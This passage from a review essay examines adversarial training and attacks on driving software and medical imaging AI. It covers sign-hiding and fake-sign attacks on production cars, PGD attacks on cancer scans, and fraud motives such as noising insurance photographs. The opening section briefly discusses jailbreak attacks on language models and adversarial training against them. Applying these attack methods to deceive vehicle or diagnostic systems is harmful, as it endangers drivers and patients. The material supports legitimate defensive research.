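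The claim that adversarial training is commonly used has the best support for language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes adversarial training against varied attacks as "a standard but flawed defense". An attacker writes a prompt to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime, and the developer trains the model to refuse. According to the same document, developers' work on robustness has made the safeguards much harder to break, though attackers can still get round them consistently. One study it mentions found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use.

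This is better evidence of use than anything in the surveys of driving or healthcare, but it is hard to apply to those fields. Prompts have no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used for images, and a developer can often add a refusal without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. A network that has to tell a tumour from a shadow can't handle a difficult image by refusing to classify it. The document also doesn't give a source for the word "standard" or the number of developers who train this way.

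### What secrecy hides

Outsiders know little even about attacks that have already happened. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that published reports left out crucial information about the company and the application. Many of the incidents came from neglect of established security and privacy practices. The paper also found little scientific work on best practice against direct attacks on AI, which weakens the claim that adversarial training is already best practice.

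Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, add that companies have no practical standard for reporting such incidents. The team included people from Microsoft, Qualcomm and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, organisations that would have to file or read the reports.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to disclose little about how they train their models. An attacker who knows how a model was trained can design an adaptive attack, and one who knows the perturbation budget can start just above it. But companies that have done nothing to defend their models can also stay silent, and even business customers have trouble telling which companies these are. Some of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said they could not assure their own clients that their AI was secure, because they could not be sure of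 their vendors' security. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, or a carmaker that buys a vision system, may be in the same position.

Someone who bought the product and attacked it could measure how well a car's sign recognition resists a given set of stickers, but could not tell from the result how the system was trained. Good resistance would not prove that the maker used adversarial training, since MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that some large models that process both pictures and text resisted attacks on driving tasks without it. A poor result would also be ambiguous, because the maker might have trained against a different attack, used too small a budget, or dropped the method before release because it made the car worse at reading ordinary signs.

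## Road vehicles: whether attacks work on real cars and whether training stops them

The best-known attack on driving software uses stickers on a stop sign. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that printed patterns on a real stop sign could hide it from an object detector, a network that finds and labels things in a picture. The evidence came from research networks, though the press had often covered similar work the year before as a threat to self-driving cars. The attack worked about 64 per cent of the time on the network it was designed for and 19 per cent on others, and the team did not try it on a commercial car.

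In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried it and two later attacks, from 2019 and 2022, on four.

### Thirty tests on four cars

The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from the best-selling brands in the United States. Wang and colleagues tested four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, they don't say which one they left out. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks built on two public research networks.

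One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack. The researchers tried three attacks on each function, building each attack on two networks, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past the altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of an empty car park. They counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

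In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two, one of which used the 2018 attack, both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks transferred between research networks. Those earlier figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The 2022 attack had the highest transfer rate (89.8 per cent) and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed against all four cars here.

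With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, although 28 such results together make a high rate overall very unlikely. The low speed also gave the cars far more chances to detect the sign than they would have on a real street. A car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 miles per hour, but less than two seconds at 35.

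Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That is probably too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test.

### How cars remember signs

Part of the explanation may be that many cars store a sign once they have detected it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds, but these cars had no time limit and kept the sign until they had passed its position.

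This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single detection is enough to store it. An attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If there are m independent moments and the attack works with probability f at each of them, the chances are

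$$P_{\text{hide}} = f^{\,m} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-f)^{m}$$

If an attack works at 90 per cent of moments (f = 90 per cent), then over ten moments it hides a sign 35 per cent of the time and almost always fakes one. An attack that works at only 10 per cent of moments would still fake a sign 65 per cent of the time.

The number of moments is the distance over which the sign is visible, divided by the car's speed and by the time the car needs to store a sign. That last figure is uncertain. The experiment shows only that one second is enough. Over 30 metres at 25 miles per hour, a storage time of one second gives fewer than three moments, and a 90 per cent attack would hide the sign about 75 per cent of the time. A storage time of a twentieth of a second gives 54 moments and a success rate of 0.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged over this whole range, and over three common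 speeds, to recalculate how well the three attacks would hide a stop sign:

| Attack | Designed for this network: average over frames | With sign memory | Transferred to six other networks: average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

These figures come from tests of research networks on printed signs photographed outdoors, with the effect of memory added by calculation. The 2018 attack is weakened most because it worked in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, so a car would almost certainly detect the sign there. The calculation also treats the moments as independent. Neighbouring frames show the same sign in the same light, so an attack that works in one will tend to work in the next, and hiding a sign is probably somewhat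 easier than calculated.

Sign memory can't explain the whole gap, though. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car on which two attacks worked did store them. The rest must have other causes, such as differences between the makers' networks and the research networks, or training that the makers have not disclosed.

### Fake signs on production cars

If this reasoning is right, attackers should do better with fake signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two production cars. The team, which includes two of the researchers who discovered the sign memory, used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that a detector labels as a particular traffic sign.

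One car displayed a nonexistent speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour, and the other displayed a "children crossing" warning. Over ten runs in each scenario, with the poster in front of the car or to one side, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The researchers moved the car away after each run to clear its memory, so that a sign stored on one run would not count on the next. Of 121 people surveyed, only 21 per cent took the posters for real signs, although just 41 per cent thought the posters were likely to appear in daily life.

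Two cars and two kinds of sign are a small sample, and nobody has run this attack on the four cars that mostly resisted hiding attacks. Still, this is the strongest published result here against cars on sale, and the attack doesn't require touching an official sign.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

Both studies on real cars recorded what appeared on the display, and neither showed that an attack made a car brake, speed up or run a stop sign. In a car with driver assistance, a person may notice that the displayed speed limit is absurd. A car that reacts to signs automatically has no such check, and researchers have mostly studied that case in simulators.

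In simulation, Ma and colleagues' fake stop sign made a self-driving car stop needlessly in all ten runs. Earlier fake signs never made it stop, because the detector recognised them only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. A car must also detect real stop signs early enough to brake.

Detection failures do not always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time could still fail against a system that also included tracking, planning and control. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that an attack can lower a detector's average score without stopping the car from braking for a pedestrian, so the average is a poor measure of danger.

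Newer driving systems may give attackers more opportunities, because a single network turns camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners, using recorded drives. For one planner, the patches raised the share of situations with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. The main danger was hitting something ahead, because the patches did not push the planned path off the road or into the wrong lane.

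*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a slower kind of attack, in which a vehicle ahead shows patterns that gradually lead the car behind it to a destination the attacker has chosen. The attack worked on 34 of 39 pairs of routes in simulation. The researchers also tried it on a small model car, which is very different from a production vehicle with a driver who might notice the wrong route.

### Training detectors against patches

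We can learn little about adversarial training from these attacks unless they are run on a detector that has been adversarially trained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the most useful comparison in *AdROD*. They trained two versions of YOLO, a fast detector common in driving research, one on patches attached to stop signs and the other on patches attached to people. They then compared both detectors with their own defence, also called AdROD.

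AdROD is trained only on ordinary pictures and is designed to keep an attacker from knowing which network to fool. For every video frame, a small generator turns random numbers into slight changes to the detector's weights, producing ten variants. Each variant gets a copy of the frame with its pixels shuffled in small blocks, in a different pattern for each variant. A patch that hides an object from one variant is less likely to hide it from all ten, and the program treats disagreement among them as a sign of attack.

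The table gives the share of attacks that worked, so lower is better. The researchers added the patches digitally to photographs.

| Target of the attack | No defence | Adversarial training on stop-sign patches | AdROD, always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, 2018 attack | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, 2023 attack | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
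| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

On stop signs, adversarial training did slightly better than the defence Wu and colleagues proposed. It helped less with traffic lights and cars, and it made the detector a little worse at finding people wearing the square patch. It also did worse than AdROD against faint, semi-transparent patterns covering the whole stop sign.

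Ordinary performance fell modestly. Mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, dropped from 0.562 to 0.539 with adversarial training and to 0.541 with AdROD. The score combines how many objects a detector finds with how often it is right. *IPG* (2025) also reports somewhat lower clean accuracy for a general detector trained on equal numbers of clean and patched images.

Adversarial training adds no processing time per frame here, whereas AdROD takes about 13 times as long per frame when it runs continuously. Run that way on a computer of the kind used in vehicles, AdROD processed 5.4 frames a second, so a car at 40 kilometres per hour would travel about two metres between frames.

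These results probably overstate how well adversarial training works. Wu and colleagues designed the patches in the table to fool the undefended detector, so the figures measure resistance to transferred attacks. Their adaptive attacks against AdROD raised the attack success rate on stop signs from 19.5 to at most 25.7 per cent, but they report no adaptive attack on the adversarially trained detectors.

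In an outdoor test, a camera on an approaching vehicle filmed a real stop sign with a printed patch on it. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. AdROD cut the attack's average success rate to 2.5 per cent, and the detector trained on stop-sign patches performed about as well. The detector trained on people did much worse, which again suggests that the match between training and attack matters most. A third party ran a separate challenge in which a vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres per hour recorded a patched sign. The stronger patch succeeded in 75.9 per cent of cases without a defence and 31.0 per cent with AdROD. The challenge did not include adversarial training. In both tests, software analysed the recordings but did not control the vehicle.

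### What sign memory does to the benefit of training

Adversarial training can add less protection when a car remembers the signs it has detected. Suppose training cuts an attack's success rate from 70 to 15 per cent at each moment, roughly what Wu and colleagues measured for stop signs, and the car has ten independent moments to detect a sign. Without training, the attack would hide the sign at all ten moments only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Training would lower that to almost zero, but memory alone accounts for most of the drop from 70 per cent.

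If training made the same improvement against fake signs, the attacker's overall chance of success would fall only from nearly 100 per cent to 80 per cent. Getting it below 5 per cent would require the attack to fail at more than 99.4 per cent of moments. The independence assumption exaggerates both results, but Wang and colleagues make the same general point that a defence against fake signs must work every time, whereas one good detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack.

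Adversarial training could therefore help most against fake signs, but it would have to work extremely well, and the tests above do not show whether it can. AdROD deals only with attacks that hide or distort real objects. Ma and colleagues tested other defences against their fake signs but not adversarial training. Against three programs that look for suspicious patches, the attacks still succeeded 83, 58 and 44 per cent of the time. The most effective of the three also cut detection of real signs to 4 per cent, which makes it useless in a car.

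### A larger loss on traffic signs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues found a much larger downside to adversarial training. They tested networks on photographs of German traffic signs, using an attack that casts a misleading shadow on the sign. None of the networks had been trained on this attack, and their only task was to identify the sign in each photograph.

| Network | Clean accuracy before training | Accuracy under attack before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy under attack after |
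|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 classifier | 95% | 56% | 74% | 69% |
| Small vision transformer | 96% | 23% | 68% | 60% |

After adversarial training, the YOLOv5 network lost 21 points on ordinary signs and gained 13 on shadowed ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when attackers alter more than about 61 per cent of the signs a car passes. For the transformer, the threshold is about 43 per cent, and the share of altered signs on any road is far below both figures.

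It is unclear why the loss was so much larger than in Wu and colleagues' tests. The tasks and measures differ. A network trained on one kind of change and tested on another also has the drawbacks of training but little of the benefit. Poorly chosen training settings could also cause losses this large. The figures are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of what a careful carmaker should expect.

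As an alternative, the researchers used vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. After ordinary training on driving pictures, six such models lost an average of about 13 points under the shadow attack, compared with 39 and 73 points for the two conventional networks. One of the six, NVILA, identified 99 per cent of ordinary signs and 86 per cent of shadowed ones. When it learned three driving tasks together, it identified 91 per cent of shadowed signs. (The paper's introduction gives a figure near 98 per cent.) Adversarial training changed the results of NVILA and another model by no more than 3 points either way.

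This is promising, but the comparison may favour the larger models. If the attack software optimised the shadows against a conventional network, the larger models would seem more robust partly because attacks usually weaken when transferred to a different model.

They also need a lot of computing power. NVILA took 80 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre processor, just within the usual 100-millisecond limit for driving, and needed about 15 gigabytes of storage. An older model, LLaVA-7B, took 851 milliseconds. MohajerAnsari and colleagues acknowledge that the computers in cars are much less powerful. All their evidence comes from image sets, including simulated pictures for the lane and vehicle tests.

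### Tracking, sensor fusion and attack alarms

A carmaker can also leave the detector unchanged and protect the system around it. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, proposes judging defences by whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, can be interpreted and use few resources. Adversarial training is weakest at adapting to new threats, and defences outside the network might help there.

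Tracking takes the least computing time of these. A second version of AdROD runs the ordinary detector and follows each object from frame to frame. Objects normally shrink or slide out of view before they disappear, so if one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the program switches on the random variants until it finds the object again. This adds only 3 per cent to the running time when nothing is wrong. In the outdoor test, the program averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack, and the attack succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time.

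Tracking can help only if the detector has found the object at least once. A car with sign memory would already have stored a stop sign by then, so the extra protection matters more for pedestrians and other vehicles, which have no fixed position to store. Speed also limits tracking. Wu and colleagues simulated a car approaching a patched stop sign, and neither version of AdROD missed a stop at up to 35 kilometres per hour. At 40, the version that ran continuously still missed none, but the tracking version occasionally did because the car had too few frames to notice that the sign had vanished.

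Sensor fusion combines cameras with other sensors, such as radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A sticker that fools a camera should have little effect on a laser, so fusion could defend against some attacks, but it helps less with signs because a speed limit is conveyed by a printed number. Some cars also lack the extra sensors. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla leaves out lidar and radar by design.

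In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the cameras of two simulated driving systems. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. They measured the effect with a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. With every frame blurred, one system's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5, even though their other sensors were working normally. Both were research systems in which a network learned how to combine the inputs, so the result does not show whether a separate emergency brake that relies on radar or lidar alone would still work.

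The second system has a safety controller that overrides risky actions, and its score generally fell less. When the blur affected only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, it scored 70 and the other system 36. But these scores come from a single route of 1,130 metres and vary a lot. Under three of nine settings for electromagnetic interference, the second system scored 100, which was higher than its score with no attack, because it had driven too cautiously to finish the undisturbed route in time.

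Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², instead of using adversarial training. It compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks each set of images against the previous one. It correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation processor. An earlier detector was 98.1 per cent accurate and had about 20 times as many parameters. AD² doesn't alter the driving network, so it reduces ordinary accuracy only if it raises a false alarm.

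The perfect score is less reassuring because the training data contained the same three attacks as the test, and no attacker tried to evade the alarm. The test also had only 1,780 clean samples. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be about 1 in 600, which at 20 frames a second would mean one false alarm every 30 seconds.

The car also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that stops the car, but leave building one to future work. If the car stops whenever the alarm sounds, an attacker can stop it in traffic by setting off the alarm.

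## Medical diagnostics: what attacks do and what robust training costs

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, mainly considers attackers who already submit data to the system as part of their job. A dermatologist who wants to mislead an insurer's software, for example, already has the photograph and routinely sends it in, whereas someone who wants to mislead a car has to put something beside the road.

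Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its software classifies the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks that each photograph belongs to the right patient, the clinic could add invisible noise to the genuine photograph instead. This would work best on borderline moles, because experts disagree about them and a reviewer would struggle to prove the software wrong.

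A drug company could also alter post-treatment scans to get the trial result it wants. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs a strong opioid might choose phrases that get the prescription past an insurer's risk software. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an insurer might hide mild diabetic eye disease from a diagnostic model to avoid paying for surgery. Murder is an unlikely motive because, as Finlayson says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), "There's way more effective ways to kill a person".

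Milder forms of this behaviour were already common in 2019. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination of codes. Doctors who follow this advice shape the input to get the output they want, without writing anything false.

### Attacks on three kinds of medical image

In a 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks on public images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 (about five brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1). They also tried visible patches that work on any image. The table gives each network's accuracy.

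| Image and diagnosis | Unaltered | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred | Patch, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Chest X-ray, collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0.00% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Skin, melanoma | 87.6% | 0.00% | 37.9% | 1.37% |

Under the white-box PGD attack, the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent, so a hospital could not protect itself by ignoring low-confidence results. The transfer attacks were easier than they might be in practice, because each substitute network had the same design as its target. The researchers argue that an attacker could often guess the design, because nearly all successful medical models of the time came from a few public networks.

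Medical images are also easier to attack than road signs in one respect. Hospitals take them from standard positions with standard exposure, so the attacker does not have to allow for changing light, distance and angle.

### Cancer scans before and after adversarial training

The most quoted figures for cancer imaging come from Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*. They trained one network to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT scans, a second on 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms, and a third on 4,000 brain lesions on MRI scans, keeping a third of each collection for testing. For adversarial training, they altered images with seven-step PGD and mixed them with an equal number of unaltered images.

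| Test images | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, ordinary training | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% |
| PGD at ε = 0.001, ordinary training | 41.84% | 45.36% | 61.36% |
| PGD at ε = 0.002, ordinary training | 26.92% | 27.68% | 24.32% |
| PGD at ε = 0.004, ordinary training | 25.64% | 23.93% | 6.36% |
| PGD at ε = 0.002, adversarial training | 67.72% | 63.39% | 87.20% |

A change of 0.004 is about one brightness step out of 255. Half the images showed cancer, so random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and the attacked networks scored much lower.

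Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the paper's abstract makes the recovery look larger than it was because it reports the undefended networks at an attack strength of 0.004 and the defended ones at 0.002. Joel and colleagues don't report how the adversarially trained networks did on unaltered scans, which is the figure a hospital would most need. They say that training on perturbations that were too large stopped the networks from learning and made them perform poorly on both clean and altered images.

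A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs still scored 71.90 per cent at 0.004, and the researchers conclude from this that medical models are more fragile than others. The comparison isn't fair, because the CT and MRI images measured 224 by 224 pixels and the CIFAR-10 images 32 by 32, which gave the attacker 49 times as many pixels to change in each medical image. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' rule for linear models, the same tiny change per pixel does more damage when there are more pixels, and this could explain much of the difference.

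Joel and colleagues also found that attacks can help identify images a model is more likely to misclassify, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. When they removed the 20 per cent of test images whose classification changed most easily under attack, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.9 points for CT, 3.7 for mammography and 5.2 for MRI. A hospital could send such images straight to a radiologist without retraining the model.

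### Separate statistics for altered images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, report that robust training need not lower accuracy. Their method changes batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal signals using their average and spread over a batch of images. These averages differ between altered and unaltered images, so a single set of values has to be a compromise. Dual batch normalisation uses a separate set for each kind of image and shares the network's other weights between them.

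Han and colleagues tested this on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans, using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.005. Ordinary adversarial training clearly lowered performance on the two small collections and lowered it less on the large one. On all three, they found no significant difference in performance between ordinary models and models adversarially trained with dual batch normalisation.

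This result is weaker than it looks because the main chest X-ray test had only 202 scans, and the researchers counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. A two-point drop in accuracy would have been a difference of about four scans, far too few to meet that threshold.

The design's accuracy on ordinary scans comes from the first set of values, and its robustness comes from the second. Hospital software can't identify which scans have been altered, so it can't select the right set for each one. Using the same set for every scan may sacrifice either robustness or accuracy, so a maker would have to test both with the setting it ships.

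Few medical groups have as many images as the large X-ray collection contains. Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) developed an adversarial training method for breast cancer diagnosis using 9,548 mammograms from two clinical collections, a twentieth of the number in the X-ray collection.

Han and colleagues did find a benefit of adversarial training even when nobody attacks the model. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most influenced each model, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with dual batch normalisation. A score between 2 and 3 means only a moderate or partial match, and the study did not test whether the maps help radiologists make better diagnoses.

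### Tissue slides and larger changes

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, and software increasingly reads digital images of these slices. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained networks to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and, separately, two types of stomach cancer. They tested each on 249 patients from a different source. They compared ResNet, a conventional network, with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate.

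They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Cancer and network | Training | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 0.00025 | PGD, ε = 0.00075 | PGD, ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Kidney, ResNet | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
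| Kidney, transformer | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | Ordinary | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet | Adversarial | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |

The kidney cancer result is about the best published case for adversarial training in medicine. Training lowered ResNet's score by 0.006 on ordinary slides and raised it by 0.503 under the strongest of these attacks. On the harder stomach task, it reduced the score on ordinary slides more and gave less protection. Dual batch normalisation gave no more robustness than ordinary adversarial training.

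Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues nevertheless recommend transformers, because these resist attacks fairly well without special training and developers do not have to predict the attack. The second reason is stronger, since the adversarially trained ResNet resisted the strongest PGD attack in the table better than the ordinary transformer did. Adversarial training did not help against AdvDrop, an attack that removes detail from a picture. Depending on the attack's strength, AdvDrop fooled the ordinary ResNet on 56 to 69 per cent of image tiles and the adversarially trained one on 69 to 76 per cent.

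The budgets were also tiny. Observers in the same study noticed the changes to ResNet's images only at about ε = 0.19, more than 100 times the largest budget used in training. When the researchers raised the budget to 0.1, PGD fooled the adversarially trained ResNet on 72 per cent of tiles and the ordinary one on 64 per cent. The researchers consider such attacks less practical because 0.1 is near the limit of what people can see, but it is still below the threshold they measured.

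### A malaria test that looked robust

Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, examined software meant for portable microscopes in places with few trained microscopists. They used 27,558 pictures of blood cells, half of them infected with malaria parasites. To make a transformer small enough for a phone, they rounded its weights to 8-bit integers, which cut its size from 110 to 28 megabytes and its accuracy from 98.01 to 97.90 per cent.

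Rounding also seemed to protect the network against a one-step attack, under which the rounded version kept 68 per cent accuracy and the original 15 per cent. But when the researchers ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, the rounded version's accuracy fell to zero, meaning it labelled every infected cell healthy and every healthy cell infected. The rounded version kept 81 per cent accuracy against attacks transferred from a smaller network of a different design. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker can get hold of the model, and a phone app gives many people that chance.

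Hasan and colleagues did not test any defences. Adversarial training might help, but it tends to need larger networks, and theirs already took about a tenth of a second per image on an ordinary processor.

One-step attacks can also make adversarial training look better than it is. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical imaging study in which such an attack cut a transformer's accuracy from 90.1 to 27.38 per cent and adversarial training raised it to 96.61 per cent. Because the retrained network did better under attack than the original did on clean images, it probably overfitted to the one-step attack, as Mądry and colleagues' networks did, and may have no resistance to PGD.

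### What lost accuracy means for patients

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that matter differently to patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test finds, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If N people attend screening and a share π of them have cancer, then losing Δ_sens of sensitivity and Δ_spec of specificity causes

$$\text{extra missed cancers} = N\,\pi\,\Delta_{\text{sens}} \qquad \text{extra false alarms} = N\,(1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{spec}}$$

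If 1 per cent of 10,000 people have cancer, a two-point loss of sensitivity means missing two more of the 100 cancers. A two-point loss of specificity means false alarms for 198 more healthy people, and perhaps biopsies for some of them. A two-point fall in accuracy doesn't show how much of the loss is in sensitivity and how much is in specificity. At this prevalence, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity, so a program that called everyone healthy would be 99 per cent accurate.

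Half the cases in Joel and colleagues' test sets were cancer, so their accuracy figures give equal weight to the rates of missed cancers and false alarms and do not carry over directly to screening. The stomach cancer network's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.754, which means that it ranks about 28 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients in the wrong order.

Whether robust training makes up for the two missed cancers depends on how often attackers alter scans. Suppose an ordinary model finds 90 per cent of cancers in ordinary scans and none in altered ones, while a robust model finds 88 per cent in ordinary scans and 80 per cent in altered ones. The robust model finds more cancers overall only if attackers alter the scans of more than about 2.4 per cent of people with cancer. Nothing suggests that attacks are anywhere near that common, and the two extra misses happen whether or not anyone attacks.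 A radiologist who also reads every scan would find some of those missed cancers, but would also find some that an attacker tries to hide.

Fraud changes this calculation, because most fraudsters would want to make healthy tissue look diseased, and patients would then have operations they do not need. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, according to the 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues. An insurer might therefore accept some loss of accuracy in software that checks claims, though each wrongly rejected claim could delay a patient's treatment.

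### Rare diseases, other hospitals and calibration

An average can hide larger losses for some patients. In Han and colleagues' study, only 2.4 per cent of the chest X-rays showed pneumonia, and for that disease the adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one. The researchers suspect this was because there were too few examples. The same could happen to patient groups that are rare in the training data, but the imaging studies above report results by disease or type of scan, not by age, sex or ethnicity.

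Muhammad and colleagues used clinical records from 1,084 people in a study of Parkinson's disease and found that attacks widened the gaps in performance between demographic groups. But the attacks tampered with the data and labels, and the models were decision trees and random forests, so this is only indirect evidence about scans and adversarial training.

Han and colleagues also tested their chest X-ray models on 22,433 images from another institution. Even with dual batch normalisation, the robust model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at finding an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. This larger test is more informative than the one with 202 scans. It suggests a small loss that the first test missed or that appears only on images from a different source.

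Ordinary differences between hospitals can reduce a model's performance more than adversarial training does. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. AUROC fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol. Adversarial training lowered AUROC by 0.006 for the kidney cancer ResNet and 0.028 for the stomach cancer ResNet. The tasks are different, but a developer with limited time would probably help more patients by collecting scans from more machines than by adversarial training.

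Even less is known about calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 scans a 30 per cent chance of cancer, about 30 will show cancer. A doctor deciding on a biopsy needs that number to be right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could keep its AUROC after adversarial training while all its probabilities became too high or too low. A product with a fixed cut-off would then miss more cancers or raise more false alarms. Good calibration on ordinary images also doesn't show that a model is robust. Rounding barely changed the calibration of the malaria network, which then got every picture wrong under PGD.

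### Whether an attacker would bother with the scan

Raff and colleagues object that an attacker could edit the patient's record more easily than the scan. This is convincing if the attacker is an outside hacker, because changing "benign" to "malignant" in a report takes no knowledge of gradients and works even if the hospital has no AI.

It is less convincing against people who handle the images legitimately. A dermatologist who photographs a mole and sends the picture to an insurer doesn't need to break into any system. A false statement in the record would not help if the insurer trusts its own software over the doctor's word. Sending someone else's picture is risky, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, and an insurer could compare them with earlier ones. Adding adversarial noise to the patient's own picture leaves those identifying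 features in place.

Hospitals also have many insiders with access to the systems that collect medical data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among them. The paper is about data poisoning, which adversarial training does not prevent. For such an attack, 100 to 500 bad training samples may be enough.

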